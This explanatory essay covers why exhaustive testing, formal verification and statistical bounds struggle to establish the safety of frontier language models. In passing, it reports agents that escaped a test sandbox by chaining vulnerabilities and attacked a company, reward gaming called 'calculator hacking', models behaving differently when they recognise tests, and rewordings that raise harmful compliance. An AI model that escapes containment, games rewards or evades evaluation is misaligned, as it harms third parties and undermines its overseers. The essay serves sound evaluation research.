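# Limits of Exhaustive Testing and Formal Verification for Frontier AI Models

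## What do "test", "verify" and "bound" mean for an AI model?

Testing and formal verification are the two established ways of checking that a computer system does what it should. A test runs the system on one case and compares the result with the one its makers wanted. Formal verification proves mathematically that a description of the system meets a stated requirement in all the cases the proof covers, without running each one. A bound falls between a test and a proof in strength, and sets an upper limit on how often the system fails. Chip designers routinely use tests and proofs. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, are much harder to check with either method, and people disagree about how much of the difficulty is permanent.

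### From weights to a working product

Most frontier models are large language models, which take in and produce tokens. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A neural network, which is a very large calculation, turns the input tokens into output tokens. Each of its internal connections carries an adjustable number called a weight. During training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The weights no longer change after training ends.

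What the finished network computes is quite narrow. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, it takes the tokens so far, works out one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A decoder picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the calculation runs again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt $p$ and a reply made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

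$$\mu_p(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

In theory, a language model's computation is deterministic until the decoder picks a token. The decoder usually draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. At temperature zero it always takes the top-scoring token, but the same prompt can still produce different replies. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers add rounded numbers, so the order of addition can change the last digits of the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server processes together. When two tokens nearly tie for the top score, this small difference can determine which one the decoder picks. A prompt that passes a test when run alone can therefore fail when the server processes it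 alongside other requests.

People use systems that include more than the network itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers usually also put a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's input. An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. In Hydari and Iqbal's example of a customer-support agent, software turns the model's reply into an action, such as looking up an account or issuing a credit. The result goes back into the model's input, along with the conversation and anything the system retrieved from memory, and the process repeats. One different token early on can lead the agent to issue a refund instead of referring the customer to a human. Fixing the random draws would not make the run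 repeatable, because live web pages and customer databases can change between runs. If other agents write part of the input, their random draws also affect the outcome.

A claim about "the model's behaviour" needs to specify whether it covers the weights alone, the weights with a particular decoder, or the whole product with its tools. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests fail to predict usefulness or risk in practice, and attributes it partly to tests that leave out the complexity of real tasks.

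### The forbidden string

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which someone can check it. One of the simplest for a language model is that it never outputs a given forbidden string, such as one person's email address. A few lines of code can search a reply for the address. Most of what people want from AI models is much harder to state precisely. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation substitutes something a program can check, such as a word match or a classifier. Even the string search would miss the address spelled backwards, but it is clear what the search counts as a violation, so any remaining difficulty with this example comes from something other than vagueness.

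The claim that a model "never" produces a forbidden string is false before anyone runs a test if the decoder draws from the full distribution. The formula that converts scores into probabilities uses an exponential, which is always greater than zero, so every string has some probability. Rounding may turn a minute probability into zero, but that is a poor basis for a safety claim. The claim is an open question only if the decoder always takes the top token or discards the unlikely ones, or if "never" is replaced with "with a probability below some figure".

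Suppose the decoder does take the top token. A tester types a prompt and searches the reply. If the address turns up, the matter is settled, because "some prompt produces the address" is an existential claim and one example proves it. If the address does not turn up, the tester has learned about one prompt. "No prompt produces the address" is a universal claim: one counterexample refutes it, and no incomplete list of passed tests proves it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write the two claims side by side for a program $P$, an input $x$ and a number of steps $s$:

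$$\text{unsafe: } \exists x\, \exists s\; \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s) \qquad\qquad \text{safe: } \forall x\, \forall s\; \neg \mathrm{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

$\mathrm{Viol}$ means that running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps has produced a violation, which anyone can check by repeating the run. Each claim is the negation of the other, but one takes more evidence to establish. Kang and Kim give the example of a July 2026 incident in which agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated that environment, but the agents got out by chaining together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

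The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the classic statement of the asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he wrote that testing a program can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Taken literally, this is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* objects that a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. Dijkstra knew that, and his remark follows from an argument about the number of possible inputs. A computer at his university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but it had to be right about all of them because nobody knew in advance which ones it would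 perform. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of the multiplier's correctness is impossible as long as one treats it as a black box, and that the only hope is to look at how it works inside.

A black-box evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box evaluator can also read the weights and the computation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add an intermediate grey-box level, where an evaluator sees some internals, such as token probabilities. They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and only briefly. Two of them had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists a separate "outside-the-box" category for training data, source code, logs and other records of how a company built the system. An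 outsider with only a chat window can run tests but can't prove anything about the weights, however good the mathematics gets.

Formal verification would have to rule out the address for every prompt at once. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the standard procedure, in which a verifier takes a description of the system, a description of its environment and a property, and either confirms that the property holds or gives a counterexample. Here the system would be the weights plus the decoding rule, the environment would be the set of permitted prompts (for an agent, also everything its tools might return), and the property would be the absence of the address.

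A proof can cover more cases than anyone could list because it deals with steps instead of individual cases. Suppose a developer places a guard behind the model to check each output before anyone uses it. This guard is a small program that releases the reply one token at a time and halts if the next token would complete the address. The released text starts empty, so it does not contain the address, and no step can add a token that completes it. By induction, the released text never contains the address, for every prompt and any model weights. Kang and Kim call this the usual shape of a safety proof, which uses an invariant, meaning a property that holds at the start, survives every step and excludes a violation.

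The proof is valid, but it covers only text that passes through the guard, not the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can run them without the guard, which is why Wadhwa and colleagues want guarantees about the model itself. An agent that can run code might also write the address into a file that the guard doesn't check.

### Bounds on a probability

A probabilistic bound is weaker than a proof of "never". It shows only that the model's probability of outputting the address is below (or above) some figure, for one prompt or across a population of prompts. BEAVER, a tool by Wadhwa and colleagues, does both.

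For a single prompt, it grows a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks every finished reply for violations. Suppose finished clean replies account for 70% of the probability, finished replies containing the address for 5%, and unfinished replies for the other 25%. The true probability of a clean reply is then certain to lie between 70% and 95%, and more computing narrows that interval. Drawing replies at random and adding up the probabilities of the distinct ones also gives a valid interval, but drawing the same reply again doesn't narrow it. In the privacy experiment, the random method needed 13 times as many runs of the network to classify prompts about equally well.

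That experiment is very close to the running example. Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether a reply of at most 16 tokens contained any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails. To get from single prompts to a population, they drew 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests under adversarial instructions, computed the interval for each, and put an ordinary confidence interval on the share of bad ones. For each of the five open-weight models they tried, at least 42% of the prompts in the set drew out a listed address more than one time in ten, with 95% confidence.

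This is a strong bound on danger, but the same experiment supports much weaker claims about safety. A prompt counted as "safe" if at least 90% of the probability was on clean replies, which is too lax a standard where a single failure matters. The guarantees also cover only replies of up to 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task, sampled at a temperature of 1. The population figure holds only for the population from which the prompts came. If the inputs a system meets in use, which engineers call its operational profile, are distributed differently from the test set, as they will be whenever attackers think of something new, the 42% may not carry over. The same would be true of a more reassuring figure.

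### What a checker can promise

A checker is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects a system that meets it. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Many tools for neural networks are sound but incomplete, so they do not approve some networks that meet the specification. BEAVER's intervals are sound at every stage, but an interval can straddle the threshold, which leaves the prompt undecided. In an experiment on insecure computer code, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

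A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Whether a given reply contains the address is decidable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that, for idealised machines with unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol. Asking whether an AI model will ever produce the forbidden string is a similar question, but Turing's theorem applies only to models that meet its conditions. Undecidability also describes a whole family of questions, so even if the theorem applies, the question for one set of weights, one decoding rule and one string still has a yes or no answer, and somebody may find a proof of it.

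### Three senses of "cannot"

People who say that nobody can verify a frontier model may mean any of three things, and the arguments in later sections depend on which one they mean.

They may mean that it is logically impossible, so that no amount of computing or cleverness would help. It is impossible in this sense to prove that a model never produces the address if some prompt does produce it. It is also impossible to deduce the universal claim from black-box tests that leave some prompts untried, or to write one procedure that sorts every conceivable program into safe and unsafe. (Some philosophers would put all verification of running software on this list.)

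They may mean that the job is finite but beyond any physical computer. Kang and Kim observe that a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so checking every state it can reach would in principle decide whether it is safe. But real machines have billions of bits, and Kang and Kim conclude that for a defender the finite case is practically no different from the infinite one. That is fair for a defender who relies on enumeration, though, as they also say, Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a real machine. Whether a finite job is feasible depends partly on hardware. A processor that does a billion multiplications a second would finish Dijkstra's 10,000-year job in about seven months. Faster chips do not make enumeration feasible for language, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of only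 20 tokens.

Or they may mean that nobody has done it yet. Kang and Kim stress that undecidability does not rule out proving a particular program safe, although in any given formal theory some safe programs have no such proof. Wadhwa and colleagues call longer replies the natural next step for their method, but say that its search grows explosively as replies get longer. So a task can be classed as "not yet done" for years before anyone learns that no physical computer could do it.

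## Could every possible input be tried?

A language model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A tester could try them all in principle, but there are too many to try in practice.

### Counting prompts

With a vocabulary of 100,000 ($10^5$) tokens, there are $10^{5n}$ possible prompts of $n$ tokens, because any token can appear at any position. There are therefore $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, the length of a fairly short sentence. A machine running $10^{18}$ tests a second since the universe began, about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds ago, would have completed $4 \times 10^{35}$ tests. That is enough to cover all prompts of up to seven tokens, of which there are about $10^{35}$. Testing every eight-token prompt would take another 25,000 times the current age of the universe.

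The imaginary machine is also far faster than any real computer. The largest supercomputers do about $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second, and running even a small model with seven billion weights on a single token takes more than ten billion operations. Better hardware hardly helps, because each extra token multiplies the work by 100,000, so a machine 100,000 times faster gets only one token further. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly $10^{80}$) were a copy of the original imaginary machine, together they would get as far as inputs of 23 tokens.

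Models routinely handle far longer texts than that. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) let reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens per reply. There are $10^{163,840}$ possible texts of that length. Several commercial models accept a million tokens, which allows $10^{5,000,000}$ possible prompts.

Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, but skipping them would leave too many to try. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, the machine would finish the 20-token prompts in less than two minutes, but by now it would still have got no further than 35 tokens. Skipping the gibberish is also risky, because many failures occur on odd inputs. In an example from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changes a model's verdict on whether two questions mean the same thing.

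### Paths through a program

Ordinary software has a similar problem. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, count the paths through a program, meaning the different routes a run can take through its instructions. A two-way branch, such as "if the mass is less than 10 units, go to line 100, otherwise carry on", can double the number of paths. A program of $M$ lines with a branch every $N$ lines therefore has $2^{M/N}$ of them. For 1,000 lines with a branch every ten lines, which is very short by modern standards, that is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. At one path a second, testing them all would take

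$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{30}\ \text{s}}{4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{s}} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}\ \text{lifetimes of the universe.}$$

Symons and Horner give $10^{13}$ because they round the age of the universe down to $10^{17}$ seconds, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Their practical threshold is less reliable. They put the largest typical program whose paths could all be tested at about 300 lines, with $2^{30}$ paths, which they give as roughly $10^8$ and five to ten years of work. But $2^{30}$ is about $10^9$, which would take 34 years at one path a second, and an automated rig testing a million paths a second would finish in 18 minutes. So the 300-line limit mostly reflects the speed they assumed. Still, a millionfold increase in speed adds only 20 branches, or 200 lines, to what can be tested in the same time.

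Paths are also an imperfect substitute for inputs. A program whose only input is a single byte can follow at most 256 paths, however many branches it contains. A program with only one path may divide by $x - 7$ and fail only when $x$ is 7. A tester who runs each path once will probably miss that failure.

Symons and Horner concede in a footnote that a large enough parallel machine could in theory run every test in the time one test takes, but they treat this as a special case. They return to parallel testing in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), where they argue that the results must also be collected. If $M$ machines sit at an average distance $d$ from the collection point, and $c$ is the speed of light, they put the collection time at about $Md/c$, which grows without limit as $M$ does.

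That formula adds up the travel times, as though each machine sent its verdict only after the previous one had arrived. Real machines can all send at once. They can also merge verdicts along the way. Two neighbours combine theirs into a single verdict on whether either found a failure, then pairs of pairs do the same, and $2^{100}$ verdicts become one in 100 rounds. The verdicts still have to travel, because machines take up room. If each path had its own machine, a cube one millimetre across, the machines would form a ball slightly bigger than the Earth. For that ball, $Md/c$ comes to some 50 billion lifetimes of the universe, but light travels from the surface to the centre in about 0.02 seconds.

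Symons and Horner are right that no fixed time limit works for programs of every size, because the ball of computers keeps growing. But its radius grows only with the cube root of $M$, so collecting verdicts is a minor problem at any size that anyone could build. The 1,000-line program can't be tested in parallel because that would take enough computers to make up a planet.

Their other reply concerns systems whose behaviour depends on their own history, such as large climate simulators. A tester can't split a run of such a system into pieces and test them separately, so each test takes a long time, but different runs can still happen in parallel.

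An AI agent has this kind of history, because much of what it reads is the result of its own earlier actions. If every action can have just ten possible results, one opening prompt can lead to $10^{36}$ histories after 36 actions, which is already more than the imaginary machine could try. Testers can instead paste a made-up history into the prompt and look only at the next action, but there are as many histories to paste in as there were runs. This shortcut also misses anything the agent changed outside its prompt, such as a file it wrote an hour ago and is about to execute.

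### Grouping inputs into classes

Software testers rarely try every input. They usually group inputs that the program treats alike and test one or two from each group. Suppose a shop's program charges postage on orders below £50. The code uses the order's value only once, to compare it with 50, so orders of £10 and £20 must get the same treatment. Tests at £10, £49.99, £50 and £200 check the rule about as well as thousands would, and they catch the common mistake of writing "more than 50" for "at least 50". Testing so few inputs is justified because anyone can read the code and see that only the comparison matters.

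A trained network has no such comparison for anyone to read. Its code performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input, and whatever distinguishes one kind of input from another is spread across the weights. Measuring which lines of code a test has run, a standard practice for ordinary software, is therefore nearly useless. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring which neurons a test has activated instead. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that the network computes, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold $t$. For a set of tests $T$ and a set of neurons $N$,

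$$\text{coverage}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

In three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons. Later measures use the range of values that each neuron produced in training. Some divide that range into sections and count how many the tests reach, while others count the neurons that tests push outside it. With all of these measures, researchers hope that tests which exercise more of the network will find more of its failures.

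Adding inputs of any kind to a test set tends to raise its coverage. The early evidence in favor of coverage did not account for this. Researchers added adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) to a test set and saw coverage rise. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of adding adversarial and ordinary images to the test set of an image classifier. The 5,000 original images covered 58.53% of the neuron sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images raised it to 64.50%. They then compared test sets of equal size across nine pairs of models and datasets, and found that neuron coverage generally did not track how many errors a set revealed. Measures of how much the network's activity on a test differs from its activity on the training data tracked errors more closely.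 The better of two such measures had at least a moderate correlation with errors on more than half of the pairs.

Aiming for high coverage may even do harm. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two attack algorithms to also activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Of 64 correlations between coverage and finding defects, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Tests with higher coverage also tended to look less natural.

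A likely explanation, from *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), is that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space these measures define, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. If so, one input from a cell can pass while nearby inputs in the same cell fail, so the cells are not classes in the sense that the postage example requires.

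Ren and colleagues found the same weakness in language models, from BERT, a 110-million-weight model released in 2018, to a seven-billion-weight version of Llama. At the lowest threshold they tried, a test set of 5,000 inputs reached 100% neuron coverage in BERT even though BERT classified every input correctly. Attack programs turned inputs like these into failures by changing characters or words. Across the models and measures, such failures added only 0.32% more coverage than harmless alterations did. Coverage usually rose with the diversity of a test set, so it is a reasonable way to check whether a test set is lopsided. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and Ren and colleagues had to leave out some measures because the computation they require grows exponentially with network size.

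These studies show that nobody has found useful classes of inputs by counting active neurons, though such classes may still exist. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover a whole region of inputs at once, but they have to establish that the network treats all inputs in the region alike, which testers of the postage program could see without a proof.

### Running the same test twice

The counts so far are based on one run per input, which isn't enough if the decoder draws tokens at random. A reply that the model gives once in 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 runs. A tester can make the draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its "random" choices, but the result then holds only for that seed. A 64-bit seed has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ values, so trying them all would multiply the work by nearly as much as adding four tokens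 to the prompt.

Always taking the top token removes the random draws but not the rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues measured how much these errors matter by running four models on 12 set-ups that differed only in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many requests they handled together. Most people run such models in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is so coarse that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives two different answers. In one example, the model's most likely next word on one set-up was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". On another set-up, "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two replies differed from that word on. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic,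 the variation disappeared on that set and was small on the other problem sets.

A customer who sends the same prompt twice to a commercial service usually can't control any of this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor gives bit-for-bit the same answer when it repeats a multiplication on the same data. The main thing that changes from run to run is the load on the server. According to a forum summary of this work, ordinary serving software produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs of one prompt. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that the load didn't affect the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

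So repeatable tests are possible, but they reduce throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a reduction of about 61.5% for the lab's first version and about 34% for a later version by another team. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more throughput than this approach, by controlling the size and shape of the batches instead of rewriting all the calculations. *Vosti* (2026) argues that the fix has to cover the whole serving system, because consistent arithmetic doesn't make results repeatable if the software that schedules requests gives it different inputs. A developer who tests on one system and deploys on another still can't assume that the results carry over.

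### Where exhaustive testing works

Exhaustive testing is practical when there are few possible inputs. A mathematical function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion, and a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in 72 minutes. Symons and Horner give the example of pacemakers, where an untested path through the software might set off a dangerous heart rhythm. Manufacturers typically keep the number of paths very low so that they can test every one, but experimental pacemakers with internet control have far too many paths for that.

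Exhaustive testing also works for some neural networks. Researchers who study what networks learn often train a small one to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are $113^2 = 12,769$ possible inputs, and an ordinary laptop can try them all. If every answer is right, that network on that computer is correct for every possible input, and nobody needs to understand its weights to establish this. Researchers also regard the handwritten-digit networks as toys, but those have too many possible inputs to try, because an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take about $10^{1,888}$ forms.

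Even a large language model could be tested on every possible input if its developer restricted the inputs enough. A product with 200 buttons that each send one fixed prompt would need 200 tests, provided the model's arithmetic is repeatable and it always outputs the most likely token. If users could instead type up to three words from a list of 1,000, there would be about a billion prompts, which would take 12 days to test at 1,000 a second. Allowing a fourth word would increase that to 32 years.

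## What do passed tests show about failures not yet seen?

When there are too many inputs to try them all, a tester can try a random sample and work out how often the system might still fail. The number of tests needed depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to establish, not on how many inputs are possible. A pollster needs about as many interviews in a small country as in a large one, and similarly, a tester facing $10^{100}$ possible prompts needs no more tests than one facing a billion.

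### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction $p$ of its uses, and a tester draws $n$ uses at random, each independently of the others. Every test passes with probability $(1-p)^n$. If they do all pass, the tester can reject any value of $p$ that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

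If a system passes $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 passed tests give a bound of 1%, and three million give a bound of one in a million. The 95% means that someone who applied the rule to many systems would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The true rate may be zero, but passed tests can't show that, because $3/n$ never reaches zero.

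Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day, and three million clean tests can't rule out that rate. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests.

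For some failures, such as helping someone make a weapon that kills thousands, once is too often. The probability of at least one failure in $N$ uses is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If the probability of failure per use, $p$, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses and 95% over three million. (In a footnote, Angell and colleagues mistakenly treat an expected count of one failure as a probability of 1.) To keep the chance of any failure in $N$ uses below 5%, $p$ has to be below about $0.051/N$. By the rule of three, establishing that takes about $58N$ tests without a failure, or 58 times as many tests as uses. For one day at a billion uses, that is 58 billion tests.

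### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA described it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. A test would have to run for about that long, which is over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

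Butler and Finelli also looked at ways around the problem. They found that extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still takes far too much testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. In experiments, separately written programs had failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain, so we can't assume that they fail independently, which would make joint failures very rare. Showing that joint failures are as rare as one in a billion takes as much testing as before.

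Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) by asking what a reasonable person should believe about a system that has run without failure. Someone who starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible, and then watches the system run for $t$ hours without failure, should give a probability of $t/(t+T)$ to another $T$ hours without failure. This probability is one half when $T$ equals $t$, so to give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, this person would first have to watch a billion, or 114,000 years. An observer who was already nearly convinced that the system was reliable would need fewer hours, but most of that observer's confidence would come from the prior belief rather than the test.

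AI developers can test much faster than aircraft makers, since one prompt may take only seconds and thousands can run at once. They can easily run three million tests, but they have more trouble meeting the assumptions behind the $3/n$ bound.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists the conditions that make tests behave like tosses of a coin. The tester must draw each one independently from the operational profile, the system and its starting state must stay fixed, and whatever judges the results must be accurate. In the simplest case, let $P_{\text{op}}(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ arrives in use, and let $O(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

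$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x P_{\text{op}}(x)\,O(x).$$

Two people who use identical software for different things can therefore have different failure rates. The number of bugs is also a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 of those faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many.

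Developers ask red teams to provoke failures on purpose. A red team picks prompts it finds suspicious, so its tests are not sampled from the operational profile. If it finds 50 failures, that number doesn't show how often users will encounter them. Finding none in 3,000 prompts is good news, but the rule of three doesn't give a 0.1% upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary users in this case.

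Tests can easily fail to be independent even without a red team. Suppose a developer writes 300 prompts and has a model produce ten versions of each. If the ten versions nearly always pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1%. But rewording a prompt can also change a model's behavior substantially. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and found that rewording could shift several open-weight models' estimated probability of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of complying was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. An operational profile therefore has to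 cover how people phrase requests as well as what they ask about.

OpenAI has tried to address this problem by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models, and its forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

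The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the set-up had been perfect. However, rates of misbehaviour also drifted within a single release, often by more than they changed between one model and the next, and changes to the system prompt may explain some of this drift. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's overall score was no better than that of a forecast that assumed the previous model's rates.

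A developer applying a test bound to real use should probably allow for errors of this size, which are much larger than the sampling error covered by the rule of three. This was also a favourable case, because OpenAI had the conversations and the study left out business customers, outside software that calls the model, and conversations with attached files. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, which is also the rule-of-three bound for 100,000 conversations without a failure. At a billion uses a day, a failure at that rate would happen 30,000 times a day.

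The requirement that the system stay fixed is just as problematic. The four releases in the OpenAI study came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so a model could be replaced within a few months. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests returns to zero whenever a model is replaced or retrained to fix a failure that the tests found. Zhao notes that reliability engineers have methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next. These methods require some reason to think that most of the system is unchanged, which is hard to give when all of a network's weights have changed. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test causes a similar problem, because users then see different behaviour from what the tester examined.

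When there are millions of replies to check, another AI model usually judges whether each one is a failure. If that judge misses half of all failures, three million clean verdicts bound the true failure rate at two in a million instead of one in a million. A tester who doesn't know what fraction of failures the judge misses can't make this correction.

### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker looks for a prompt that works and then reuses it, rather than drawing prompts from the operational profile. Three million tests will almost certainly miss a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a billion prompts, but someone who knows the right prompt may be able to trigger it every time.

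Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put a simple lower bound on the damage. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of uses come from an attacker, that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and that each such output does at least $\lambda$ of harm. If no use has a negative loss that offsets this, then

$$\text{expected loss per use} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

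If one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs £10,000, the expected loss is at least a penny per use, or £10 million a day at a billion daily uses. The guard's average error on ordinary outputs isn't part of this calculation, so reducing it doesn't lower this loss unless attacks also fail more often.

The bound is mathematically almost trivial, and Amer and colleagues say that the three quantities are assumptions. The hard part is determining $\sigma$, which depends on the attackers' skill and can rise suddenly if somebody publishes a new technique. We can be certain that $\sigma$ is zero only if the guard blocks every forbidden output, which no sample of passed tests can establish.

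A random sample of real traffic contains attackers' prompts in the right proportion only for the period it covers. Attackers change what they send when they learn what gets through, and the release of a new model gives them a reason to start looking.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats every passed test alike, so it ignores how likely the model was to fail each one. Two prompts may both get a safe reply even though the model would give a harmful one to the first prompt once in 100 tries and to the second once in a billion. A single try can miss many such failures, as Angell and colleagues found when they gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

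The judge's false alarms may inflate that second figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would report at least one harmful reply for 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless. The same judge flagged harmful replies to only 17.9% of requests from another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate is probably below one in 10,000, though it could vary with how a model refuses.

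Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures that testing hasn't produced. They call the chance that a random reply to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. If $n$ prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

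$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which is the earlier formula with a separate failure rate for each prompt. Most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so the problem is to guess how bad the worst prompt will be among, say, 90,000 when the tester has seen only 900.

To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$. They take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above each value:

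$$\log P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Extending the line to the point where that share is $1/90{,}000$ gives the forecast. The reason for using a straight line is found in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods. The largest values in samples from many different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that prompts should follow the Gumbel distribution, but they mainly check whether this assumption works.

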